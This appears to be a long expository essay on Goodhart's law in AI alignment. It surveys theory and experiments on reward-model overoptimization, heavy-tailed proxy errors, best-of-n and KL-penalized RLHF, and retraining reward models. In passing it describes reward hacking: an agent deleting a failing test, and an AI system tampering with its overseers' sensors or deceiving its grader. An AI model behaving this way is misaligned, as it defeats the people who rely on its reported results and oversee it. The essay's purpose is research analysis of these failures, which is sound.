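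A more damaging objection to the margin-of-error argument is that an optimizer doesn't need to push anything to an extreme. It only has to find a high-scoring state that is easy to reach, whatever that does to the goods the proxy omits. Separating the counted goods from the omitted ones sometimes takes less ability than doing the job, though Marks assumes it takes great ability. A programmer whose only goal is to make a failing test pass can repair the program or delete the test, and deleting the test is easier. Here the margin of error is narrow even for a weak agent. Whether proxies are safe at a given level of capability therefore depends on how hard it is to score well honestly compared with dishonestly, which varies from task to task.

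Another reader argued that the race can go badly in many more ways than it can go well, so anyone who expects it to go well must explain why. Counting possibilities is weak evidence without some idea of how likely each one is. Most ways of joining steel beams don't make a bridge, but engineers don't choose among them at random, and companies likewise test their proxies before relying on them. WebGPT's success with best-of-64 is evidence for its proxy at that level of optimization, however many other proxies would have failed. The demand for an explanation is more reasonable when someone proposes to run a much stronger optimizer than anyone has tested.

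### Learned models and the missing nose

The town manager's score fails because it gives two services no weight. A score learned from thousands of residents' choices would be more likely to give them roughly the right weight. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that this difference undermines Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. Yudkowsky's examples leave out one component of value entirely. Leaving out boredom, for instance, results in a future that repeats the same perfect moment forever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks wrong, yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A person trying to write down human values from memory makes the kind of mistake a child makes when drawing a face from memory.

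Suppose the score for the town's budget counts all four services but gives parks and libraries only 90% of their proper weight. A manager who can spend freely then produces a total value of 6.92, almost exactly the maximum. The value falls to 6.57 at half the proper weight and to 5.36 at a tenth. Near the right weights, the loss grows with the square of the error, so small errors reduce the value very little. This holds without any coupling between the services, so Grace's point does not depend on Marks's.

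Grace adds that people already differ in their values, and that one person might reach different conclusions after different periods of reflection. A future run by an AI system whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than one run by other people. How close an AI system's values must be to human values is then a quantitative question, and Grace says nobody knows the answer.

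A passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* challenges the idea that ordinary differences in human values are harmless. Classical utilitarians want to increase happiness and reduce suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. The two groups can think and live in very similar ways, but with unlimited power the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second would leave it empty. The example is effective against the idea that ordinary differences are harmless, but less effective against Grace's claim about small errors, because negative utilitarianism gives happiness zero weight, which is like leaving the nose off a face.

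Jenner and Treutlein object to the analogy itself. A face generator shows that a network can draw samples that resemble its training data. To get results better than any in the data, a developer would have to optimize against a network that scores how face-like an image is, and the highest-scoring image is not a face. They also distinguish two kinds of small error. An error of at most ε everywhere is harmless, as the bound above shows, but a proxy can also be almost perfect in ordinary situations and completely wrong in a few unusual ones. Their example is an AI system that tampers with its overseers' sensors so that everything looks fine to them. A reward model trained on the overseers' judgments would score that outcome highly, and more judgments of the same kind would not correct the error.

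This reply succeeds against a maximizer, but under light selection, such as best-of-4, the generator's typical quality matters more than its worst output. The judge's mistakes matter more under heavier optimization, and attacks on strong Go programs suggest that learned judges can have serious flaws that ordinary play never exposes. Grace's evidence is about how often bad outputs occur in typical samples, while Jenner and Treutlein's objection is about how highly the judge scores them. How often bad outputs occur reveals little about how they score, so the example of faces doesn't show that a learned model of human values would withstand heavy optimization.

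### Good behaviour without a perfect grader

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner argues that developers should not look for a judge that withstands every attack. He calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural", and gives the example of a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. If she brings him up to want whatever plan she would rate most highly, he has a reason to look for plans that she overrates, so her judgment must be sound for every plan he can think of. If she instead brings him up to want to work hard, his idea of hard work may be imperfect, but he has no reason to seek out cases where it misleads him, because he would get less work done if he were fooled.

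On this view, having an imperfect value differs from maximizing an imperfect proxy. A person whose love of learning is slightly skewed towards test-taking tricks still learns a lot. Turner thinks developers could train an AI system in the same way, by rewarding the right behaviour until the corresponding aims guide its decisions. The reward would shape those aims during training, but the system would not pursue the reward itself.

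Critics reply that nobody knows how to instil the right aim reliably either. If training goes wrong, a system meant to pursue high grades deceives its grader, and a system meant to have aims of its own may compete with people for resources. The distinction between these systems also does not protect best-of-n, which selects the highest-graded answer whatever the aims of the model that wrote it. It helps more with reinforcement learning, where a chatbot can learn to give good answers without modelling the grader. Even there, whenever the chatbot happens to produce overrated answers, each update makes them more common, so errors can accumulate without any deliberate search. Turner's argument applies best to a system that plans ahead, because its aims determine whether it looks for the grader's mistakes.

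## A score that equals the goal plus an error: when more selection always helps

Whether optimization ends up selecting mostly overrated answers depends on how common large errors are compared with large true values. In a simple statistical model, an answer's proxy score is U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the error. Every proxy fits this form because X is defined as the difference between score and value, so the model's predictions depend on what one assumes about X. Under the most convenient assumptions, more selection always helps, even when the proxy is very noisy.

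### Normal errors

Suppose V and X are independent and both are standard normal. The proxy is then poor and ranks two random answers correctly only 75% of the time. Value and error have the same spread, so on average they contribute equally to a high score, and an answer that scores U has an expected true value of U/2. If the error's variance is ε² times that of the value, the expected true value is U/(1 + ε²).

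The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so best-of-1,000 would yield 3.24 if the company could select on V. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest U averages about 4.58, and half of that, 2.29, is true value. Best-of-1,000,000 yields 3.44, compared with 4.86 for selection on V. At every n, the company gets 71% of the true value that a perfect proxy would give. This is a large shortfall, but true value keeps rising as n grows.

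### Light and heavy tails under a KL penalty

The good result depends on the normal distribution's very thin tails. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how errors with other distributions affect reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They call an error heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, that is, if e^(tx)·P(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0.

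Their favourable theorem assumes that V and X are independent and light-tailed and that V has no upper limit. The average V under the ideal policy then grows without limit as the penalty strength β goes to zero. The reason is easiest to see with normal errors. The ideal policy's weighting factor, exp(U/β), equals exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). Since X is independent of V, the second factor does not change the distribution of V. The policy therefore reaches the same average V as a policy trained on V itself with the same β. The only harm from the error is that some of the divergence goes into raising X. When V and X have equal variance, half of it does, so a divergence of 10 nats raises the average V to 3.16, compared with 4.47 if there were no error.

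With heavy-tailed error, the calculation fails because the average of exp(X/β) is infinite for every β. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence below ε. Suppose the chance that a score exceeds t is 1/t³. The starting chatbot then scores above a million once in 10¹⁸ answers. A policy that does so once in 100,000 answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by at least 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. With a normal tail, the same change would produce a KL divergence of millions of nats.

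A divergence this small can hardly affect the true value. If V is standard normal, 0.0003 nats can move its average by about 0.02 at most. The policy's reward can therefore be arbitrarily high while its true value barely changes. This part of the argument requires a light-tailed V but not independence.

The damage is smaller than "catastrophic" suggests, because the policy is almost identical to the starting chatbot. The company has wasted its training run but has not made the product much worse. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to raise reward and divergence together, which could still increase V.

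They expect worse results when engineers adjust the penalty to hold the divergence near a target. In their toy model, a policy can vary the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it games the score, and how extreme the gamed scores are. More extreme gaming increases the divergence, so to stay near the target the policy has to game less often or give worse ordinary answers. Once the gamed scores are huge, giving worse ordinary answers reduces the reward far less than gaming less often does.

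To see whether training would produce this failure, they trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, with a target divergence of 0.5. The proxy reward was a reward model's score, treated as the true value, plus an artificial heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later, the word filled the completions and the proxy reward passed a billion. The experiment shows that training can push a model into a heavy tail that is easy to reach, but the researchers had added this one themselves, and they note that clipping the rewards would have prevented the result.

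Replacing KL with a different penalty also helps. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the Rényi divergence of order α > 1, which is log E[(π/π₀)^α]/(α − 1), with the average taken over the starting policy's answers. Because the probability ratio is raised to a power, the penalty is large when a policy makes very rare answers much more likely. The policy above with a KL of 0.0003 nats has a Rényi divergence of 18 nats at α = 2. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the average proxy reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, though not for power laws as heavy as the one in this example. In their experiments, higher-order penalties also kept the proxy closer to the gold reward than KL did. However, the penalty treats a rare answer that is truly excellent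 the same as a rare error.

### Keeping only the highest scores

Best-of-n applies no penalty. It resembles a simpler procedure that keeps only answers with U ≥ t and then raises t. For independent errors, Kwa and colleagues prove two further results about this procedure:

- If P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) → 0, as with normal error, then E[V | U ≥ t] → ∞ for any V that has a finite average and no upper limit.
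- If X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, and the tail of V is lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t, then E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V], the average before any selection.

The difference comes from the most likely way to reach a high total. With two standard normal variables, reaching 10 as 5 + 5 has a relative likelihood of e⁻²⁵, while 10 + 0 has e⁻⁵⁰. High scores therefore come mostly from answers with a good deal of both value and error. If the likelihoods instead fall off as exp(−√x), 5 + 5 has e⁻⁴·⁵ and 10 + 0 has e⁻³·². One variable then makes up nearly all of the total, and if the error has the heavier tail, that variable is nearly always the error.

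With independent error, the average V can never end up below its starting point, because a higher V always makes it easier to pass the threshold, but it can rise and then fall back. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n for n up to 65,536, with V spread twice as widely as most of the errors. With normal error, the average V rose throughout. They also combined three heavy-tailed errors (a lognormal and two Student t distributions) with two distributions of V. In five of these six cases, the average V began to decline at an n of around 100 or 1,000, and in the sixth it peaked much later. With the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, selection never raised the average V. Several of the heavy-tailed reversals therefore began at values of n that a company could easily run, rather than only at very large n.

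*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, studies the same model but classifies outcomes by the correlation between proxy and goal among the top fraction α of scores. Goodhart's law is *weak* if this correlation goes to zero as α shrinks and *strong* if it becomes negative. (Majka and El-Mhamdi later use the same words but define them by the goal's average.) Independent normal error counts as a very weak case. With equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 over all answers and about 0.2 among the top millionth, although the goal's average is higher there than among lower-scoring answers.

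Exponential error, which lies on the border between light and heavy tails, gives a plateau when the goal has a maximum. Suppose the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error averages 0.1. Once the threshold is above 1, every selected answer needs some error to pass. Raising the threshold further reduces the number of good and bad answers that pass by the same factor, so the average goal stays at 0.90.

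If the error follows a power law and the goal is bounded, strong Goodhart occurs. As selection tightens, the average goal rises, then falls sharply and returns to where it began. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on safe selection for this case, α ≈ √(ρ⁻² − 1), where α is the fraction selected and ρ is the correlation before selection. By this limit, even with a correlation of 0.99, it is unsafe to select more strictly than the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

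These figures, which seem to count strongly against the skeptics, come from only one pair of distributions. When the goal also followed a power law, with a thinner tail than the error, the strong effect in the example began only at about the top one in four million. When the goal had the heavier tail, the correlation among top scorers went to 1 and selection worked extremely well. The effect of selection therefore depends on which tail is heavier and by how much.

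### The tails of real reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (words or pieces of words). They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences generated by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random text looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's on the chatbot's text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The chatbot's text is the more relevant test because, in practice, people start from a model that already produces coherent text.

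Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences, using a method designed to find inputs that break a chatbot's safeguards. The best sequence scored only about 2.2 and had a probability of around e⁻¹³⁴⁰ under Llama. A policy that gave this answer 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Ordinary selection that kept only the top answer in about 600,000 would produce the same divergence and gain far more.

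This is decent evidence that the two models had no enormous scores that a KL-penalized optimizer could reach with little KL divergence. It is weaker evidence about the error, because V and X could both have heavy tails that cancel in the sum, although Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. Their search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Even a light tail limits only how large the errors get, not which answers have them.

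Estimates of tail shape are also less reliable than they look. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, fitted tail distributions to the toxicity scores of text from four language models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to change the tail index, which is positive for heavy tails, by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was only 0.009. All four models also appeared to have very heavy tails, with indices of 0.9 to 1.2, but the indices fell to near zero or slightly below when Zhou accounted for the scores' upper limit of 1.

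Both mistakes produced a false difference or a false heavy tail, so they don't suggest that the reward models' tails were actually heavy. They do show how much data a firm conclusion requires. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates were stable under a fitted tail distribution. The standard error formula Zhou uses gives an uncertainty of about ±0.07 around an index of zero for a fit to the top 5% of 16,000 scores, so such a fit would miss a slightly heavy tail.

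Tails may also differ between prompts. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate the tail's shape for each prompt and select more cautiously when it is heavy. Across tests of mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preference, their method did better than fixed rules, including plain best-of-n. Their scores have a maximum, and they call a tail heavy when many answers score close to it. This differs from the sense of the term used above, so their result doesn't contradict the light tails reported there.

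### Errors that depend on the value

The least plausible assumption in the favourable theorems is that error is independent of value. A reward model that overrates confident prose, for example, makes its largest errors on fluent nonsense. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems to fail in practice, and they show that it is not enough to assume instead that the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value.

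In their counterexample, V is standard normal. When V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a variance of 4, and otherwise there is no error at all. The proxy is thus unbiased everywhere and perfect for the best answers. Keeping roughly the top third of scores gives an average V of about 0.74. Keeping the top 3% gives only 0.31. If the same error applied to all answers independently of V, the top 3% would average about 1.0. Removing the error from the best answers makes the result worse, because mediocre answers still get lucky boosts and excellent ones no longer do. (Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of the average V under ever stricter selection. The limit works out at 1, because answers with V just below 1 need the least luck, but V stays bounded either way.)

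More selection can still help when the error depends on the value. Majka and El-Mhamdi let the value V and the error X be jointly normal with any covariance c. If V has variance a, X has variance b and a > b, the average V among scores above m grows like m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c), which is always positive. But joint normality makes the expected value a linear function of the score, so it rules out the failure people worry about, where a proxy starts out positively related to the goal and then reverses.

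With other kinds of dependence, the lower bound that independence guaranteed no longer holds. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of the goal, but a heavier tail where the goal is worse. Selection then drives the average goal to minus infinity. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a heavy-tailed example in which the goal falls to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. The error's tail alone therefore doesn't reliably predict how much selection harms the goal.

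Kwa and colleagues found light tails in open reward models, yet Gao and colleagues had seen the gold reward fall under optimization. Kwa and colleagues explain this discrepancy by dependence between error and value: a policy reaches high error by triggering features that the reward model scores highly and people dislike, so high error and low value occur together. They also mention that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails. Dependence seems the most plausible of the three explanations because it doesn't require undiscovered extreme scores, but they did not test it directly.

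### One flaw in a thousand

Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a true value of −1 and a flaw that adds 100 to its score. All other answers have standard normal values and correct scores. The proxy puts 99.8% of random pairs in the right order, so it would pass any ordinary accuracy test. The table shows the expected true value under best-of-n. For comparison, the last column shows the result when the same errors occur independently of true value.

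| n | Flawed answers are worth −1 | Flaw strikes at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.51 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.17 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | −1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 3.24 |

When the flawed answers are bad, value peaks at about n = 100. By about n = 1,500, the company would do better to return a random answer, and at n = 10,000 nearly every question gets a flawed answer. Whether the same proxy is safe or ruinous therefore depends on how large n gets.

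When the flaw occurs at random, best-of-10,000 also returns a flawed answer almost every time, but that answer is the best of about ten flawed ones. As n grows, there are more flawed answers to choose from, and the value recovers. The error here is bounded and independent of V, so its tail is as light as possible. The value eventually grows without limit, but it first falls from about 2.3 to 0.9. The favourable theorems describe a limit, so they don't rule out a reversal within the range of n that a company uses.

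Reinforcement learning makes this flaw worse because the ideal KL-penalized policy depends on the scores themselves, so the size of the bonus matters a great deal. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so a bonus of 10 would do as much harm as a bonus of 100. When the flawed answers are worth −1, the KL-penalized policy's average value never exceeds about 0.01 at any plausible penalty strength, because flawed answers take over before good ones gain much. Clipping all scores at 5 raises that maximum to about 0.85. A real training run learns only from the answers it samples, so it could go a while without sampling a flawed one, but it will probably sample one if it draws many thousands of answers.

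*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a more general version of the same pattern. An agent that maximizes a proxy brings about catastrophe if it is capable enough, unless specifying the proxy took an astronomical amount of information. But if people limit the agent's capability enough, some proxy improves on the present, however little information they provide about what they want. The second result guarantees only that such a proxy and limit exist, and people still have to find them.

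Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that people can't find the limit in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal and so nobody can know the tail of the error. They consider strong Goodhart a plausible default for general-purpose AI. But not knowing the tail doesn't by itself make strong Goodhart likely, and people can sometimes find the limit. For example, a company can sample answers from its chatbot and have people read the highest-scoring ones. A flaw that affects one answer in 1,000 would turn up about 16 times in a sample of 16,000.

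If readers find no flaw in that sample, the company can be 95% confident that flaws of this kind affect fewer than about one answer in 5,300. A flaw that rare starts to lower the average value only at about n = 400, so the check supports best-of-100 but not best-of-10,000. The check assumes that readers recognize flawed answers, and it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which can make a rare flaw common by changing the chatbot.

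## Reward models tested against a simulated human judge, 2022 to 2026

Paying people to judge answers for many reward models, at many levels of optimization, is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges in their 2022 experiment, and several later studies have copied the design. The results support the view that Goodhart effects are mild over a wide range of optimization. But the gold reward eventually falls in many of these experiments, and a large reward model is only a rough substitute for a person.

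### The 2022 experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). OpenAI had trained it on human raters' choices for InstructGPT, an early model that follows written instructions.

A version of GPT-3 trained on human demonstrations wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions. The gold model scored both answers, and the experimenters always recorded the higher-scoring one as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons, kept 10,000 for checking, and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy, using best-of-n with n as high as 60,000 and reinforcement learning mostly without a KL penalty. They measured gold reward in standard deviations, with the starting policy's average set to zero.

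One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores are erratic on a single question but follow smooth curves when averaged over many.

### How gold reward rises and falls

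Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold reward R fits these formulas:

- for best-of-n, R = d(a − b·d)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b·log d)

The values of a and b depend on the proxy and the method. In the best-of-n formula, a is the initial rate of improvement and b determines how soon gold reward starts to fall. The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). It returns to zero at d = a/b, where the distance is twice that at the peak and the divergence is four times as large.

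Halving b therefore doubles the distance to the peak, and at the peak it quadruples the divergence and doubles the gold reward. The table shows the effect on n, using made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.354 for the worse proxy.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, b = 0.354 | Gold reward, b = 0.177 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 19 | 2.0 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.62 | 1.26 |
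| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.34 | 1.39 |
| 8,100 | 8.0 | 0.00 | 1.41 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | −0.37 | 1.39 |

Gold reward peaks at best-of-19 with the worse proxy and at best-of-8,100 with the better one. At best-of-8,100, the worse proxy does no better than picking an answer at random. With the better proxy, any n from 1,000 to 60,000 gives a gold reward within about 2% of the maximum. A company using the better proxy would have little reason to worry about gold reward falling, because going far past the peak would take an enormous number of samples per answer.

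Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the formula predicted the gold reward well. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the starting policy. However, an alternative with a finite slope there extrapolated much worse.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), then falls more gently than the best-of-n curve. Gold reward returns to its starting level only at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the peak divergence. For both methods, the skeptical claim that every increase in the proxy helps fails past the peak, but the weaker claim that the final policy beats the starting one holds through much more optimization.

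### Larger proxies, more comparisons and larger policies

Gao and colleagues found that a and b changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a hardly changed, and larger proxies had a smaller b. They interpret b mostly as the effect of errors on unusual answers, so a smaller b means that the proxy stays accurate further from its training data. With larger proxies, the peak was further out and higher, as the skeptics would expect.

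Above about 2,000 comparisons, adding more also raised gold reward and reduced the later decline. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't change the gold reward, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. When they optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, the larger one gained less because its answers were better to begin with. But gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. If more capable models found a proxy's flaws faster, the larger policy should have peaked earlier. Two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, though, and both models are weak by current standards.

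### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also push the peak outward by collecting new comparisons during training. Suppose they divide a run of total distance d into k rounds and train a new reward model before each one. If every round starts afresh on the reinforcement learning curve, each contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)). The total is

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k),

so retraining adds b·d·log k to the gold reward. The peak moves to k times the original distance and is k times as high. With four rounds, the policy could move 16 times as far in nats before gold reward fell.

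This calculation by Gao and colleagues assumes that a and b are the same in every round and that the distances add up. It can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, since it would then predict unlimited gold reward. It also leaves unchanged the part of the shortfall that comes from ordinary noise in the scores.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried four rounds of retraining on a smaller scale. Their policy had 410 million parameters and most of their proxies had 70 million. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled new answers to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, gold reward collapsed to negative values when divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergences for every way of combining the data, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. Pooling the comparisons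 from all rounds worked best.

The improvement slowed after about three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after four in every setup tested. The results also depended heavily on which policy each round started from. Starting from the previous round's policy, as the formula assumes, gave the worst results. That policy had already overoptimized, and with this design average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between a round's initial and final policies led to steady improvement on average, but the most badly overoptimized runs did not recover.

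These experiments don't directly test the formula, because its gain comes from keeping each round short, while Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round and often went past the peak. Their results do show that retraining the reward model may not repair a policy that has already gone wrong. Restarting the policy avoids this problem but loses the progress made in earlier rounds.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* proposes the more pessimistic hypothesis that, during retraining, policies and evaluators adapt to each other and settle on shared blind spots. Wolf and colleagues, by contrast, found that the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed on average with each round. But the gold model, which by definition makes no mistakes, supplied all the labels in their experiments. The experiments therefore could not reveal blind spots shared by the labeller and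 the proxy, the kind that retraining is least likely to remove.

### How the gain depends on the amount of preference data

In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues derived a limit on how much gold reward a given number of comparisons can yield. They assumed that the gold rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Under this assumption, a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the starting policy can raise its average gold reward by at most σ√(2K).

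The amount of comparison data sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest, so a policy can't do better than choosing the best of those 2M. The expected gain from that choice is at most about σ√(2 log(2M)). The smaller of the two limits applies.

A simple procedure comes close to this limit. Take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which uses up the M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The expected gain from choosing the best answer is roughly σ√(log(2M)), which falls short of the limit by a factor of only √2. The achievable gain therefore grows like √min(log M, K). (The full result also includes the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt, which is left out here.)

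When data are the limiting factor, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, which means raising M, the number of comparisons, to the fourth power. A company with 10,000 comparisons would need 10¹⁶, or more than a million from every person alive. By the same rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only 40%.

The experiments are better evidence than the proof, which assumes that the answers' rewards are independent. Under that assumption, comparing two answers teaches a reward model nothing about a third. But a real reward model can learn from some comparisons that correct code is better than broken code and apply this to programs it has never seen, so the proof understates how useful data are.

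For those experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers to as many as 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site. They tested best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward across all values of n.

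With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the curve A + B√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve in √M explained 80.3% and a straight line in M 57.1%, so returns clearly diminish fast. The exact rate is less certain, because a curve in log M explained 99.0%. If that curve is right, doubling the gain requires only roughly squaring M. For the two larger proxies, the √(log M) curve fit significantly better. Because of the constant A, the fourth-power rule isn't exact even where the √(log M) curve fits best.

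The pattern held when the researchers added a good deal of noise by drawing each preference at random, with probabilities set by the gold scores. This changed a third of the labels, but the same functional form still explained about 95% or more of the variation. The pattern also held when they replaced best-of-n with reweighting the sampled answers as the ideal KL-penalized policy would.

This law doesn't settle whether gold reward plateaus or falls beyond the supported divergence, because Aouad and colleagues fitted it only to the peaks. In their theory, gold reward plateaus. Their ideal proxy scores each answer at its expected gold reward given all the comparisons, so any policy's average proxy score equals its average gold reward, and raising one can't lower the other. Gold reward can therefore fall as the proxy score rises only if the reward model overrates the answers that optimization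 favours, which a real network trained on limited data can easily do. The proof limits how much gold reward can gain but doesn't rule out such a fall.

A company would also struggle to achieve these peaks. Aouad and colleagues used the gold reward to find the best n, but a company doesn't have that reward. It would have to estimate the peak by paying people to judge answers at several values of n. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a policy, so their results aren't direct evidence about the larger shifts in behaviour that reinforcement learning can cause.

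### Judges that write out their verdicts

Many developers now use *generative reward models*, which are language models that read two answers and write down which is better. Some give only the verdict, and others reason in writing first. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov studied both kinds as judges of creative writing.

A gold model with 32 billion parameters learned to judge pairs of stories from Reddit, with the story that had more votes counted as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. Judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned from the gold model's choices and were then used to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO (direct preference optimization). In this method, the policy writes two new stories, the judge chooses one, and an update makes the chosen story more likely relative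 to the other.

The researchers rated the policies on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. For judges that give only a verdict, each doubling of the judge's size was associated with a gold-model rating about 136 points higher, equivalent to winning 69% of comparisons. The gains continued when the judge was larger than the policy. A policy with 4 billion parameters reached ratings of 1,467, 1,513 and 1,630 with judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion. The relationship was less regular for judges that reason before giving a verdict, and the fit rests on only 16 combinations of models, but the general pattern agrees with what Gao and colleagues found for ordinary reward models.

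Accuracy on a fixed test was a much poorer guide. At every size, judges that reason before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model on human-written stories more often than judges that give only a verdict. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges produced policies with a higher peak gold rating. In five of the eight, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain the result.

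Comparing two versions of a judge from the same training run avoids this difficulty. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of the test pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, attributes such failures to the policy's move away from the original data. A judge's wrong verdict on one pair of stories can also change the policy much more than a wrong verdict on another.

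Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence for a more convenient rule, that reward models with equal losses on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well. Their reward models were all of one type and trained in the same way. The rule may still be a rough guide in such cases, but the result from the single training run suggests that it is too imprecise for choosing between similar judges.

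The Reddit experiment also produced a reversal in one run with a reasoning judge. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The two scales aren't comparable, but after a drop of 301 points, the gold model would be expected to rate the earlier policy's story higher 85% of the time. By step 460, the policy's gold rating was slightly below the 542 of a policy that had learned from an untrained judge.

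### The cost of too much caution

In these experiments, the simulated judge's score peaked and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Even so, strongly restricting that movement often gave up a larger gain in the score than the decline it prevented.

In the 2022 experiment, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score for a given divergence but not the gold reward. Its effect on gold reward was about the same as stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. Raychev and colleagues varied the penalty strength β in online DPO from 0.1 to 0.002. The weakest penalty did best, with a peak gold rating above 1,100, compared with less than 400 for the strongest. The runs were fairly short, so it is unclear whether this ranking would hold after much longer training.

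Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) tested another cautious optimization method in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Standard robust optimization allows for some error in the learned scores and chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward. Their method instead minimizes *regret*, which is how far the policy's reward falls short of the best it could have obtained if the true scores had been known.

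Suppose a reward model gives two answers scores of 1 and 0.9, and the errors in those scores could total as much as 0.5. Ordinary optimization always gives the first answer. Standard robust optimization gives each answer half the time, regardless of which scored higher. Minimizing regret gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%, which hedges against errors while still favoring the answer with the higher score.

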